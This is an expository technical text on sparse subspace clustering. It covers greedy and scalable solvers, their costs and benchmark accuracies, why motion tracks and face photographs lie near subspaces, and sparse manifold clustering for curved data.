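Sparse subspace clustering runs $N$ regressions, each over the other $N-1$ points, then stores the similarity graph and computes $L$ eigenvectors of the graph's $N \times N$ Laplacian. The table shows how the time and memory for these steps grow, leaving out constants and the number of solver iterations. The middle column is for ADMM with dense matrices, and the right-hand column is for a greedy method that gives each point at most $d$ nonzero coefficients.

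| Step | Dense | Greedy and sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the coefficients | $N^3+nN^2$ | $dnN^2$ |
| Storing the graph | $N^2$ | $dN$ |
| Computing the eigenvectors | $N^3$ | $LdN$ |

For a million points in 500 dimensions, lying on subspaces of dimension 10, a dense coefficient matrix would fill 8 terabytes, while storing ten coefficients per point would take only about 160 megabytes. At $10^{12}$ multiplications per second, a single dense ADMM iteration would take about twelve days, and the whole greedy computation about an hour and a half. Sparsity removes the memory problem, but the time the greedy search takes still grows with the square of the number of points.

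When the graph is sparse, the eigenvector step can be practical for large $N$, because an iterative solver only multiplies the Laplacian by vectors, and each product takes one multiplication per edge. The solver needs many iterations when the eigenvalues it has to separate are close together. Dyer and colleagues call this step intractable for large $N$ even when a greedy method computes the coefficients, which is too pessimistic for sparse graphs.

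### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Dyer, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2013), in *Greedy Feature Selection for Subspace Clustering*, replaced the $\ell_1$ program with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which picks the points for each reconstruction one at a time. To rebuild $x_i$, it keeps a residual, the part of $x_i$ not yet explained, which at first is $x_i$ itself:

1. Find the data point, other than $x_i$, whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value, and add it to the chosen points.
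2. Project $x_i$ onto the span of the chosen points. The new residual is $x_i$ minus this projection.
3. Stop if the residual is short enough or the number of chosen points has reached a limit. Otherwise return to step 1.

The coefficients of the last projection go into $C$, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

In the earlier example of two perpendicular planes with six points each, the horizontal plane's 45-degree point has an inner product of 0.866 with its neighbours at 15 and 75 degrees. Suppose OMP picks the one at 15 degrees. The residual then points to 105 degrees, where there is another data point, so OMP picks that point and finishes, with coefficients of 0.866 and 0.5. The $\ell_1$ program would use the two neighbours instead, with coefficients of lower $\ell_1$ norm. Both answers are subspace-preserving. For the horizontal plane's 15-degree point, OMP first picks a point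 from the wrong plane, because the vertical plane's 15-degree point has an inner product of 0.933 with it. OMP fails on the same four points as the $\ell_1$ program.

You, Robinson and Vidal (2015), in *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved a condition that closely resembles the one for the $\ell_1$ norm. Run OMP on each point of a subspace using only its own points, and scale all the nonzero residuals to length 1. The solutions are subspace-preserving if

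$$\max_{w,\,x}|\langle w,x\rangle|<r ,$$

where $w$ ranges over these residual directions, $x$ over the foreign points, and $r$ is the smallest inradius, as before. The $\ell_1$ condition has the same right-hand side, with dual directions in place of residual directions. There is one dual direction per point but up to $d$ residual directions, so a foreign point has more chances to lie close to one of them.

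A simpler sufficient condition is that every inner product between points in different subspaces is below $r^2$, which is 0.75 for $r=0.866$. The earlier 2013 condition is much stricter, limiting these inner products to 0.33 if the subspaces intersect. For random subspaces, the bound on $d$ is the same as for the $\ell_1$ program, but the guaranteed probability of success is slightly lower.

OMP also succeeds on all independent subspaces. It may select points from other subspaces along the way, but their coefficients are zero once the reconstruction is exact. The guarantee therefore holds only if OMP runs until the residual is zero. Stopping after $d$ steps, as You and colleagues did in their simulations, may leave points from other subspaces in the solution.

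With noise, the residual drifts out of the subspace. In *Provable Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering using Greedy Neighbor Selection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore need a separate inequality for every step to limit how far the residual has tilted towards another subspace. They also found that plain matching pursuit, which subtracts only the projection onto the latest point, can tilt the residual less and cluster better when the subspaces are well separated.

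### How fast and how accurate OMP is

Chong You and colleagues sampled as many as 99,990 points from five random 6-dimensional subspaces in 9 dimensions. At 6,000 points, the most they tried with an $\ell_1$ solver, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) was between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster. It was less accurate, but the difference shrank as the points became denser. The speed-up was smaller when OMP was compared with a better $\ell_1$ solver. On 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, OMP took 761 seconds and the $\ell_1$ method took 13,605. OMP was also more accurate, at 91.3% against 85.6%, although it put twice as much of its coefficient weight on the wrong digits.

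Results for OMP on all 70,000 MNIST digits conflict. Abdolali and colleagues measured 48% accuracy, while *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* reports 82% on the same kind of image features. The second experiment gave k-means eleven eigenvectors instead of ten. A likely explanation for the gap is that, with ten, a small detached piece of the graph took up one of the eigenvectors. On exact data, OMP never uses more than $d$ points per reconstruction, so its graphs have few edges and pieces can detach more easily.

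The running time grew roughly as the theory predicts. In Abdolali and colleagues' tests, going from two digits to all ten multiplied the number of images by 4.7 and OMP's time by 19, from 0.7 to 13 minutes.

Other greedy rules can choose better points in similar time. Hashemi and Vikalo use orthogonal least squares, which divides each inner product by the length of the candidate's component outside the span of the points already chosen. This scores a candidate that mostly repeats earlier choices by what it would add. In simulations with up to 5,000 points, their version ran almost as fast as OMP. They also made points from different subspaces similar by adding a random multiple of one common vector to every point. Their version stayed accurate, while OMP's results became much worse.

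### Keeping only the largest inner products

Thresholding stops after the first step of OMP. It links each point to the $q$ points with which it has the largest absolute inner products. These are its nearest neighbours by angle if a point and its negative count as the same. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* proves that spectral clustering on this graph succeeds even if the subspaces intersect, though the guarantee allows less noise when the affinity between subspaces is higher. *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* notes that the assumptions are similar to those in the analysis of the $\ell_1$ program.

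Thresholding works when a point's neighbours on its own subspace are closer than the points on other subspaces. Independence of the subspaces does not guarantee this. Suppose two independent planes in four dimensions have both principal angles equal to 10 degrees, and each plane has a point every 30 degrees, with the points on the two planes lined up. Each point then has an inner product of 0.985 with its counterpart on the other plane and at most 0.866 with its neighbours on its own. Every point's strongest link is therefore wrong, while the $\ell_1$ program makes no errors. With a point every 5 degrees, each point's two strongest links would be correct.

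The choice of $q$ matters too. In the perpendicular planes, the 45-degree point gets two correct links at $q=2$, but at $q=3$ it also gets a wrong one, because the next point in its own plane is 60 degrees away. Self-expression avoids this because it stops adding links once the point is reconstructed.

Thresholding needs no regressions and stores only $qN$ links, but a direct search still computes all $N^2$ inner products. Tierney, Guo and Gao (2017), in *Efficient Sparse Subspace Clustering by Nearest Neighbour Filtering*, use nearest neighbours as a first filter and solve each regression over only $k$ points, which cuts the regression's memory to $kN$. Abdolali and colleagues object that finding the neighbours is still quadratic in $N$ and that the filter can split a subspace. On the two-circle data, a point's nearest neighbours can all lie on its own shifted circle, so the filter removes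 the points that would link one shifted circle to the next.

### Rebuilding everything from a subset

To get below $N^2$, a method must avoid comparing all pairs of points. The simplest way is to cluster a random subset and assign every other point to the nearest resulting group. Abdolali and colleagues found this fast but unreliable. With a subset of 5,000, it reached 68% on the full MNIST collection. A less drastic option is to run regressions for only some of the points. In *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering via Ordered Weighted $\ell_1$ Regression*, Oswal and Nowak (2018) use a penalty that selects correlated points together, so that a few regressions link many points. They report speed-ups of 20 to 30 times on synthetic data and 4 to 8 times on real data.

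Another option is to reconstruct each of the $N$ points from only $M$ chosen points. The computation for the regressions then grows linearly with $N$ if $M$ stays fixed. In *Large-Scale Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Landmarks*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2019) chooses the $M$ points either uniformly at random or as the centres of a rough clustering.

Uniform sampling can easily miss a small group. If a 5-dimensional subspace holds 1% of the data, a random sample of 500 has a 44% chance of containing fewer than five of its points, which is too few to span it.

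Exemplar-based subspace clustering, which dates from 2018, was designed for such unbalanced data. *A fast and Accurate Similarity-constrained Subspace Clustering Framework* (2021) describes its selection rule as a farthest-first search. The search starts from a random point and keeps adding the data point that is most expensive to rebuild from the exemplars $X_0$ chosen so far, where the cost is

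$$f(x)=\min_c\ \|c\|_1+\frac\lambda2\|x-X_0c\|_2^2 .$$

Adding an exemplar never raises a point's cost, so the search can skip any point whose cost from an earlier round is below the highest cost found so far in the current round.

If $\lambda$ is very large, a point outside the span of the exemplars has a far larger objective value than any point inside it. Each new exemplar is then linearly independent of the earlier ones until they span all the data. If the subspaces are independent, the first $d_1+\cdots+d_L$ exemplars therefore contain a basis of every subspace, however few points it has. Dyer and colleagues proved the same for a similar rule, which adds the point farthest from the span of those already chosen. A drawback of the rule is that outliers become exemplars early, because they are the hardest points to reconstruct.

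The resulting coefficients link points only to exemplars, so the algorithm adds an edge between two points if they use the same exemplars in similar proportions. Searching for such pairs directly is again quadratic, although the coefficient vectors are short and sparse.

### Several random subsets

Combining several sets of anchors makes the result depend less on any one set. To choose each set, Abdolali and colleagues split the data along random directions until there are $k$ cells, then take the point nearest the centre of each cell. Isolated outliers are rarely near a centre, so few of them become anchors. Each set gives its own graph, and the final eigenvectors give more weight to links that appear in most of the graphs.

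Agreement matters most when the subspaces are close together. In a simulation with 3,000 noisy points on three close 10-dimensional subspaces, one set of 1,000 anchors gave an accuracy below 70%, while nine sets with the same total gave over 99%. A single large set did worse than a small one because there were more wrong points to choose from.

For a fixed number of anchors, all three computational requirements grow linearly with $N$, but more groups need more anchors. With 100 anchors per digit in each of five sets, going from two digits to ten increased the running time from 0.6 to 18 minutes, so anchors were no faster than OMP on this test.

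*Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* uses dropout to draw new random subsets. It removes each point from the dictionary with probability $\delta$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-\delta)$. On average, this is equivalent to adding a squared $\ell_2$ penalty on the coefficients. If all points have length 1, the penalty has weight $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so dropping 90% of the points gives a weight of 9. In practice, the method runs a version of OMP on 15 random dictionaries and averages the coefficients. The average can use up to 15 times as many points as a single run, which gives a better connected graph. A consensus version repeats the process, pulling each run towards the average.

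The dictionaries still grow with $N$, so the work remains quadratic. With 15 dictionaries that each keep a tenth of the data, the total is about 1.5 times that of plain OMP. But separate machines can share the work, and none has to hold the whole dataset.

The method did best in its own comparison, which used the 70,000 MNIST digits and 12,390 images of German traffic signs in 14 categories of unequal size:

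| Method | Digits, accuracy (%) | Digits, seconds | Signs, accuracy (%) | Signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | 81.6 | 281 | 82.5 | 15 |
| Elastic net | 93.7 | 933 | 86.1 | 33 |
| Randomised anchors | 87.2 | 585 | 78.4 | 223 |
| Exemplars | 90.9 | 597 | 90.2 | 32 |
| Dropout | 96.3 | 219 | 95.3 | 3 |
| Dropout with consensus | 96.3 | 417 | 95.5 | 7 |

The exemplar method, which was meant to handle unbalanced data, beat the other earlier methods on the unbalanced signs, but dropout beat it without any special provision for small groups. The experimenters tuned every method with the true labels, so all the accuracies are optimistic. The reported times favour dropout because they include only the slowest of its 15 parallel tasks, plus the spectral clustering.

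### Half a million points

The largest real dataset in Abdolali and colleagues' tests is Covertype, with 581,012 records of forest plots and seven types of tree cover. The elastic net reached 53.5% accuracy in 24 hours, OMP 48.8% in 13 hours, and anchors between 48.4% and 48.9% in 4 to 11 hours. One tree type accounts for 283,301 of the records, so putting everything in a single cluster would score 48.76%, about the same as OMP. The methods can run at this size, but only the elastic net clearly found any of the true grouping.

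The 50,000 CIFAR10 images, which fall into ten classes, were no easier to cluster. OMP and the elastic net scored about 10%, no better than chance, and the anchor-based method reached 26%. Abdolali and colleagues attribute the low scores to the images not lying on linear subspaces, a problem that a faster solver cannot fix.

Recent work makes every step linear in $N$ and also learns a transformation of the images. *Scalable Deep Subspace Clustering Network* (Mrabah, Bouguessa and Sami, 2025) does this with a small set of landmarks. *LoomSC* (Mrabah, Melki and colleagues, 2026) starts from least-squares regression. Like low-rank subspace clustering, it replaces the regression's factors with 1 for the $m$ main directions of the data and 0 for the rest. This gives $C=PP^\top$, where $P$ has one row $p_i$ per point and only $m$ columns, so the computer never has to store $C$.

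Computing the usual weights $|\langle p_i,p_j\rangle|$ would still require going through all pairs of points. LoomSC squares the inner products instead. The square $\langle p_i,p_j\rangle^2$ is the inner product of two longer vectors, one listing the suitably scaled products of all pairs of entries of $p_i$ and the other doing the same for $p_j$. These vectors have $m(m+1)/2$ entries, and the eigenvectors of the whole graph can be computed exactly from a square matrix of that size. For $m=100$, the matrix has 5,050 rows regardless of the number of points.

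The computational burden now comes from $m$ instead of $N$. LoomSC's guarantee covers only independent subspaces and requires $m$ to equal the sum of their dimensions. For 100 subspaces of dimension 10, $m$ would be 1,000 and the small matrix would have 500,500 rows and fill 2 terabytes, so one would need the version of the algorithm that never stores the matrix. LoomSC was at least 99.8% accurate on synthetic data with up to 500,000 points, but the real image collections in the same study have at most 7,200 images.

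## Evidence from moving objects and faces

Videos of moving objects and photographs of faces are better tests of subspace clustering than CIFAR10 or Covertype, because physics predicts that the data for each object or face lie near a subspace of a particular dimension. A low score on CIFAR10 or Covertype could mean either that the method failed or that the data never lay on subspaces.

### Why a rigid motion gives a subspace

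To separate the moving objects in a video, a program tracks many points through $F$ frames. Each data point is one track, which lists a point's horizontal and vertical positions in every frame and so has $2F$ coordinates.

The derivation assumes an affine camera, for which a point's position in the image is a linear function of its position in space plus a constant. Real cameras make nearer things look larger, but the effect is small if an object is much farther away than it is deep. The front and back of an object 1 metre deep and 20 metres away differ in scale by about 5%.

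Let $(X,Y,Z)$ be the position of a tracked point along axes fixed to its object. These three numbers never change, because the object is rigid. In frame $f$ the point appears at

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_f\\v_f\end{pmatrix}=A_f\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\end{pmatrix}+b_f ,$$

where the $2\times3$ matrix $A_f$ depends on the camera and the object's rotation, and $b_f$ also depends on where the object is. Stacking all the frames gives the whole track:

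$$y=\begin{pmatrix}A_1&b_1\\\vdots&\vdots\\A_F&b_F\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The large matrix is the same for every point on the object and has four columns, so all the object's tracks lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most 4. Since the last coordinate is always 1, they also lie in an affine subspace of dimension at most 3.

This argument limits the dimension of each subspace but does not rule out overlap between subspaces. Two objects that do not rotate relative to each other have the same matrices $A_f$ if their axes are aligned. Their affine subspaces are then parallel, and their linear subspaces overlap. Two parts joined by a hinge also have overlapping subspaces, because the hinge's track belongs to both.

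### Results on Hopkins 155

*A Benchmark for the Comparison of 3-D Motion Segmentation Algorithms* (Tron and Vidal, 2007) compared four methods on 155 video sequences of checkerboards, traffic and jointed objects. The collection, known as Hopkins 155, has 120 videos with two motions and 35 with three. The videos have between 15 and 100 frames and between 39 and 556 tracks (*Adaptive Low-Rank Kernel Subspace Clustering*, 2017). People labelled the tracks by hand and removed the outliers, so the benchmark does not test outlier detection. More than 150 articles had used it by 2016, according to its creator's Boston University page, *Motion segmentation*.

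Elhamifar and Vidal found that, as predicted, the first four singular values of a motion's tracks were clearly above zero and the rest were very close to zero. After they subtracted the mean track, the drop came after the third singular value, as expected for an affine subspace of dimension 3.

They then compared six methods. The table gives the mean percentage of tracks that each one misclassified. Local subspace fitting is an older method that compares subspaces fitted to each point's nearest neighbours.

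| Method | Two motions | Three motions | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local subspace fitting | 4.23 | 7.02 | 4.86 |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 2.89 | 8.25 | 4.10 |
| Low-rank representation | 4.10 | 9.89 | 5.41 |
| Low-rank representation, post-processed | 2.13 | 4.03 | 2.56 |
| Low-rank subspace clustering | 3.69 | 7.69 | 4.59 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 1.52 | 4.40 | 2.18 |

Sparse subspace clustering had the lowest error overall, but post-processed low-rank representation did slightly better on videos with three motions. The sparse method's median error was zero, so it made no mistakes on at least half the videos, and its mean error comes from a minority of difficult ones.

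The model also predicts that the tracks of $L$ motions fit into $4L$ dimensions. For two motions in 30 frames, 8 dimensions should hold nearly all the information in the original 60. When Elhamifar and Vidal used PCA to reduce the data to $4L$ dimensions, the overall error of every method changed by less than 0.6 percentage points, except that of post-processed low-rank representation, which rose to 3.74%.

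The evidence that the model fits the data is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods. *Motion Segmentation by SCC on the Hopkins 155 Database* (2009) reports that spectral curvature clustering has errors of 1.41% on videos with two motions and 4.85% on videos with three. The average over all the videos is about 2.2%, the same as for the sparse method and roughly half the error that Elhamifar and Vidal's comparison lists for spectral curvature clustering.

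*Rank/Norm Regularization with Closed-Form Solutions* reports that even the plain shape interaction matrix $VV^\top$ reached 75.56% accuracy, and treats this as confirmation that the noise is small and the motions are roughly independent. This is weak evidence, because putting every track in one cluster would score at least 50% on any video with two motions. Since $VV^\top$ separates independent subspaces perfectly on noise-free data, the 24% error more likely reflects its sensitivity to noise.

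*Uniform Hypergraph Partitioning* (2016) reports that the best known result on Hopkins 155 at the time came from a method other than subspace clustering. That method used epipolar geometry, which relates two perspective views of the same rigid object. If a point appears at $(u,v)$ in one frame and $(u',v')$ in another, the nine products of an entry of $(u,v,1)$ with an entry of $(u',v',1)$ satisfy a linear equation that is the same for every point on the object. The vectors of products for each object therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most 8. After this transformation, perspective data also form a union of subspaces, but one that is harder to cluster because two different 8-dimensional subspaces of a 9-dimensional space share 7 dimensions.

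### Why photographs of a face lie near a subspace

For photographs taken from a fixed position under changing light, the prediction comes from the way matte surfaces reflect light. A matte, or Lambertian, surface looks equally bright from every direction, and its brightness depends only on how directly it faces the light. With one distant lamp, pixel $p$ has brightness

$$I_p=a_p\max(0,\;n_p^\top s),$$

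where $a_p$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $n_p$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at that pixel, and $s$ points towards the lamp and has a length equal to its strength. If every part of the surface faced the lamp, the maximum would have no effect. The image would then be linear in the three entries of $s$, and all images would lie in a 3-dimensional subspace. The maximum makes the parts that face away dark, which breaks this linearity.

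Spherical harmonics restore approximate linearity. They are the sphere's analogue of sine waves, with $2k+1$ of them at each degree $k$, and higher degrees vary more rapidly. The function $\max(0,n^\top s)$ varies slowly with $n$, so low degrees describe it well. Over a whole sphere, degrees 0, 1 and 2 account for 37.5%, 50% and 11.7% of its squared size, or 99.2% in total. These degrees contain $1+3+5=9$ harmonics. Evaluating each one at every $n_p$ and multiplying by $a_p$ gives nine basis images. Different combinations of distant lamps change only the weights on these images, so the photographs lie near a 9-dimensional subspace.

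*Nine Points of Light* credits this result, which holds for convex matte objects, to Basri and Jacobs. *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects* (2013) reports that the share captured by nine dimensions is about 98% on average for random distant lamps, but notes that there is no guarantee for extreme lighting. Faces are not convex, so a nose can cast a shadow on a cheek, and skin is partly shiny. *Nine Points of Light* notes that images with cast shadows still lie near a subspace of somewhat higher dimension.

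A photograph shows only the half of the surface that faces the camera, which makes some of the nine basis images nearly redundant. Ramamoorthi calculated in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images* that five principal components account for 97% of the variance in images of a face. The first accounts for 42% and the fifth for 2.1%. The photographs are therefore spread very unevenly over their subspace, unlike the uniformly distributed points that much of the theory assumes.

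### Results on Extended Yale B

The standard test for faces is Extended Yale B, with 64 frontal photographs of each of 38 people under different lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal reduced each photograph to 48 by 42 pixels, so the data have 2,016 dimensions. The singular values of one person's photographs fall steeply until about the ninth, as predicted, but then decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. Shadows and reflections are a likely cause.

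Elhamifar and Vidal clustered photographs of groups of 2 to 10 people in three ways. In the first two, they applied robust PCA, which splits a data matrix into a low-rank part and a part with few nonzero entries, and clustered only the low-rank part. They applied it to each person's photographs separately in the first and to everyone's together in the second. In the third, they clustered the original photographs. The table gives mean errors in per cent.

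| Method | 2 people, original | 10 people, original | 10 people, cleaned separately | 10 people, cleaned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local subspace fitting | 32.80 | 60.42 | 35.31 | 62.40 |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 16.62 | 73.02 | 63.80 | 63.07 |
| Low-rank representation | 9.52 | 38.85 | 0.15 | 35.89 |
| Low-rank representation, post-processed | 2.54 | 22.92 | 13.02 | 32.55 |
| Low-rank subspace clustering | 5.32 | 30.36 | 0.00 | 21.82 |
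| Sparse subspace clustering | 1.86 | 10.94 | 0.89 | 11.46 |

On the original photographs, the sparse method had the lowest error by a wide margin. Its program included the matrix $E$ for gross corruption, which suits shadows that affect only some of the pixels. But the figures for 10 people come from just three trials, because Elhamifar and Vidal divided the 38 people into groups of 10, 10, 10 and 8 and drew each set from a single group. The sparse method's median error over those trials was 5.63% and its mean was 10.94%, so its error in the worst trial must have been above 21%. The figures for two people come from 163 pairs.

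Separate cleaning reduced the error to below 1% for three of the four self-expressive methods. The exception was low-rank representation with post-processing, which made its result much worse. Low-rank subspace clustering made no errors, although it is reliable only when the subspaces are independent. The subspaces of ten people therefore seem far enough apart to separate, and most of the error on the original photographs comes from corruption.

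The experiment is less conclusive about whether each person's photographs lie near a subspace, because cleaning each group separately requires knowing the correct groups and pushes each one towards low rank. It shows what happens when the model holds, but does not test whether the model held before the cleaning. The corruption is partly a departure from the physical model, which ignores cast shadows and shine.

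Cleaning everyone's photographs together needs no labels, but it slightly increased the sparse method's error. Elhamifar and Vidal suggest that joint cleaning pulls all the images towards one common subspace, which reduces the angles between different people's subspaces. Handling the corruption within the self-expression program avoids this.

Spectral curvature clustering still failed after separate cleaning, so the model was not the problem in its case. For subspaces of dimension 9, it needs sets of ten images of the same person, but the chance that ten images drawn at random from these 640 photographs all show the same person is less than one in a billion.

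### Measured angles and the theory

Elhamifar and Vidal also measured the smallest principal angle between each pair of subspaces. It was always below 10 degrees for motions and between 10 and 20 degrees for faces. The theorem for disjoint subspaces requires an angle above 60 degrees for dimension 4 and above 70 for dimension 9, so it covers neither dataset. The theorems for random subspaces do not describe the faces either, because two random 9-dimensional subspaces in 2,016 dimensions would have a smallest angle of about 82 degrees. All faces have a similar layout, which probably explains why their subspaces nearly share a direction.

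The theorem for independent subspaces holds whatever the angles between them, and the subspaces here could be independent, because three motions need at most 12 of about 60 dimensions and ten faces need about 90 of 2,016. However, the theorem requires exact data. A point of length 1 can be as little as 0.17 from a subspace 10 degrees away, so an error of that size can move it onto the wrong subspace. Motion tracks are accurate enough that small angles do little harm, but shadows on faces often cause errors much larger than 0.17.

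Affinity takes into account all the angles between two subspaces, not just the smallest. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues measured affinities above 0.75 between the activities in their two motion-capture recordings, yet sparse self-expression misclassified only about 4% of the points. The method therefore works on real subspaces that are much closer together than its guarantees cover.

The two benchmarks also differ in their nearest neighbours. In Hopkins 155, almost every track's few nearest neighbours belong to the same motion, so a method based on neighbours already does well. In Extended Yale B, the nearest neighbour of many photographs shows a different person, often because the lighting is similar. The faces are therefore better evidence for self-expression as a way to find the groups, and the videos for the union-of-subspaces model.

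### How far to trust the scores

Every method received the true $L$, so these errors don't include mistakes in estimating it. Elhamifar and Vidal gave the sparse program a noise term and required the coefficients to sum to one for motion, but used a term for gross corruption instead for faces. The user therefore needs to know what kind of data errors to expect. The exact weight mattered less on the videos, where the error stayed below 2.5% over a wide range of weights.

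Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Post-processing cut the error of low-rank representation on videos from 5.41% to 2.56%, a much larger change than the remaining gap between it and the sparse method. Haeffele and colleagues later also attributed a significant part of deep subspace clustering's reported gains to an ad hoc post-processing step.

Some earlier published scores were wrong. The numbers assigned to clusters are arbitrary, so a scoring program must first match the clusters to the true groups. Elhamifar and Vidal found a fault in the function that computes errors in the original code for low-rank representation. The published results for low-rank subspace clustering relied on that function, and the method's correct errors on Hopkins 155 are higher. The corrected results for post-processed low-rank representation also differ from the published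 ones, though Elhamifar and Vidal do not say in which direction.

### Data without a physical reason for subspaces

Geometry gives a subspace dimension of 4 for rigid motion before anyone looks at a video. No comparable law gives the dimension for handwritten digits or everyday objects. A 12-dimensional flat may approximate the variations of one digit, but researchers have to find that number from the data. Accuracy is correspondingly uneven, ranging from about 96% on features of handwritten digits to near chance on CIFAR10.

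A high clustering score on digit images is also weaker evidence that the data lie near subspaces. Images of the same digit often resemble one another, so a graph can connect them correctly even if they lie on a curved surface. A sharp drop in each group's singular values would be better evidence, as would new images that fall close to the fitted subspaces.

Learned transformations have shown the opposite pattern. *Self-Supervised Deep Subspace Clustering with Entropy-norm* (2022) reports that its neural network did far better than linear methods on most object and digit datasets but poorly on faces, possibly because its training could not capture the subtle differences between them.

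## Curved data: sparse manifold clustering and deep networks

Sparse self-expression works because a point on a flat can be written as a combination of other points on the same flat, however far away they are. This no longer holds for curved data. For example, two circles in the plane, centred on the origin with radii 1 and 2, each span the whole plane, so they share one linear subspace, and scaling every point to length 1 makes them coincide. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues describe in language models is also a curve.

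A manifold of dimension $d$ looks like a $d$-dimensional flat near each of its points but may bend over longer distances. A circle has dimension 1 and the surface of a ball has dimension 2. To cluster data on several manifolds, researchers have either made self-expression local, so that each point is written as a combination of nearby points only, or trained a neural network to flatten the data first.

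### Neighbours chosen by sparsity

The simplest local method links every point to its $K$ nearest neighbours, but it fails when manifolds run close together. In *Learning All by Selecting A Few*, Elhamifar and Vidal found that 3.9% of photographs in a set of two people's faces had a nearest neighbour showing the other person. The share with at least one such neighbour rose to 35.2% among the four nearest and 64.8% among the ten nearest.

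Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Sparse Manifold Clustering and Embedding*, instead choose the neighbours by solving a sparse program. On a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, a suitable set of $d+1$ nearby points spans a flat that passes close to the target point. For each point $x_i$, let $u_j$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $x_i$ towards $x_j$, and let these vectors be the columns of $U_i$. The program is

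$$\min_{c}\ \lambda\sum_{j\ne i} q_j|c_j|+\tfrac12\|U_ic\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\ne i} c_j=1,\qquad q_j=\frac{\|x_j-x_i\|}{\sum_{t\ne i}\|x_t-x_i\|}.$$

The squared term is small when the chosen directions nearly cancel, so that $x_i$ lies close to the affine span of the chosen points. The weights $q_j$ penalize distant points more heavily, and the constraint prevents every coefficient from being zero. The link weights are the coefficients $c_j$, each divided by the distance from $x_i$ to $x_j$, then rescaled to sum to one. If the directions cancel exactly, these weights reconstruct $x_i$, so the method is affine self-expression with a penalty on distance.

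Suppose two long parallel lines are 0.5 apart, each with a point at every whole number. The point $(0,0)$ is closest to $(0,0.5)$, which is on the wrong line. Its neighbours on the correct line, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, lie in opposite directions, so coefficients of ½ on each make the squared term zero. No data point lies below $(0,0)$ to cancel the upward direction to $(0,0.5)$. If $\lambda=0.1$ multiplies the distances themselves, the optimal coefficients are 0.475 on each of the correct neighbours and 0.05 on the wrong one. The link weights are then about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A graph that linked each point only to its nearest neighbour would link $(0,0)$ only to the wrong line.

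### Dimension, groups and coordinates from one graph

The number of chosen neighbours estimates the manifold's dimension, because a point needs two neighbours on a curve, three on a surface and $d+1$ on a $d$-dimensional manifold. The estimate can differ from point to point, so the manifolds can have different dimensions. But the analyst has to choose a cut-off below which coefficients are ignored. In the parallel-lines example, three coefficients are nonzero, and counting all of them would give the line an estimated dimension of two.

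Spectral clustering on the same graph's link weights gives the groups. Within each group, the next few eigenvectors of the Laplacian give an embedding, a short list of coordinates that describe where each point lies on its manifold. This works because eigenvectors with small eigenvalues take similar values at strongly linked points, so they change gradually along the manifold. For the photographs of two people, Elhamifar and Vidal obtained one cluster per person, with coordinates that varied with the direction and amount of light.

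*On Clustering and Embedding Mixture Manifolds using a Low Rank Neighborhood Approach* (2016) notes that sparse neighbourhoods help separate the manifolds but cause problems in the embedding.

In Elhamifar and Vidal's experiments, the method reportedly handled very closely spaced manifolds, uneven sampling and holes, and estimated the manifolds' dimensions. A later, larger test suggests a modest advantage over flat methods. In *Geometric Analysis of Nonlinear Manifold Clustering*, Shinde, Ding and colleagues (2024) clustered CIFAR images after passing them through CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. Sparse manifold clustering reached 86.9% accuracy on the ten-class set, compared with 85.8% for the elastic net, a flat method. With 100 classes, the accuracies were 68.6% and 66.6%.

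### Curvature, edges and crossings

*Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* lists two assumptions behind local methods, which papers often leave unstated: the manifolds are smooth, and every point has enough neighbours on its own manifold. How many are enough depends on the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the manifold at that point. If the nearest $d+1$ points on the manifold lie within a distance $\rho$, Shinde and colleagues show that the flat through them misses the target by at most

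$$\frac1\kappa-\sqrt{\frac1{\kappa^2}-\rho^2},$$

provided the manifold does not bend back on itself within that distance. On a circle of radius 1, the bound is 0.13 for $\rho=0.5$ and 0.005 for $\rho=0.1$. Reducing $\rho$ five times takes about five times as many points on a curve, but about 625 times as many on a manifold of dimension 4. Sampling is therefore a severe constraint unless the dimension is low.

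No guarantee exists for the original program, because its sum-to-one constraint is difficult to analyse. Shinde and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and rebuilt each point from data points instead of directions. They proved that a point is then linked only to points on its own manifold, under conditions on the manifold's curvature, the density and spread of nearby points on it, and the separation from points on other manifolds. For flat subspaces and equal distance weights, these conditions reduce to the earlier requirement that the incoherence be smaller than the inradius.

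They checked the conditions on two trefoil knots, which are closed curves, placed in 100 dimensions. With 40 points on one knot and 120 on the other, the conditions failed at every penalty weight they tried. With 160 points on the larger knot, some weights satisfied them. The theorem provides no method for finding such a weight, and it assumes noiseless data.

Points near an edge can be linked to the wrong manifold even when the manifolds are flat. If the two parallel lines both start at 0, every neighbour of $(0,0)$ on its own line lies in the same direction, so these directions cannot cancel. At $\lambda=0.1$, the program gives coefficients of 0.475 to $(1,0)$ and 0.525 to $(0,0.5)$. After division by distance, 69% of the link weight goes to the wrong line. A few such points need not spoil the clustering, but in high dimensions a large share of the points may lie near an edge.

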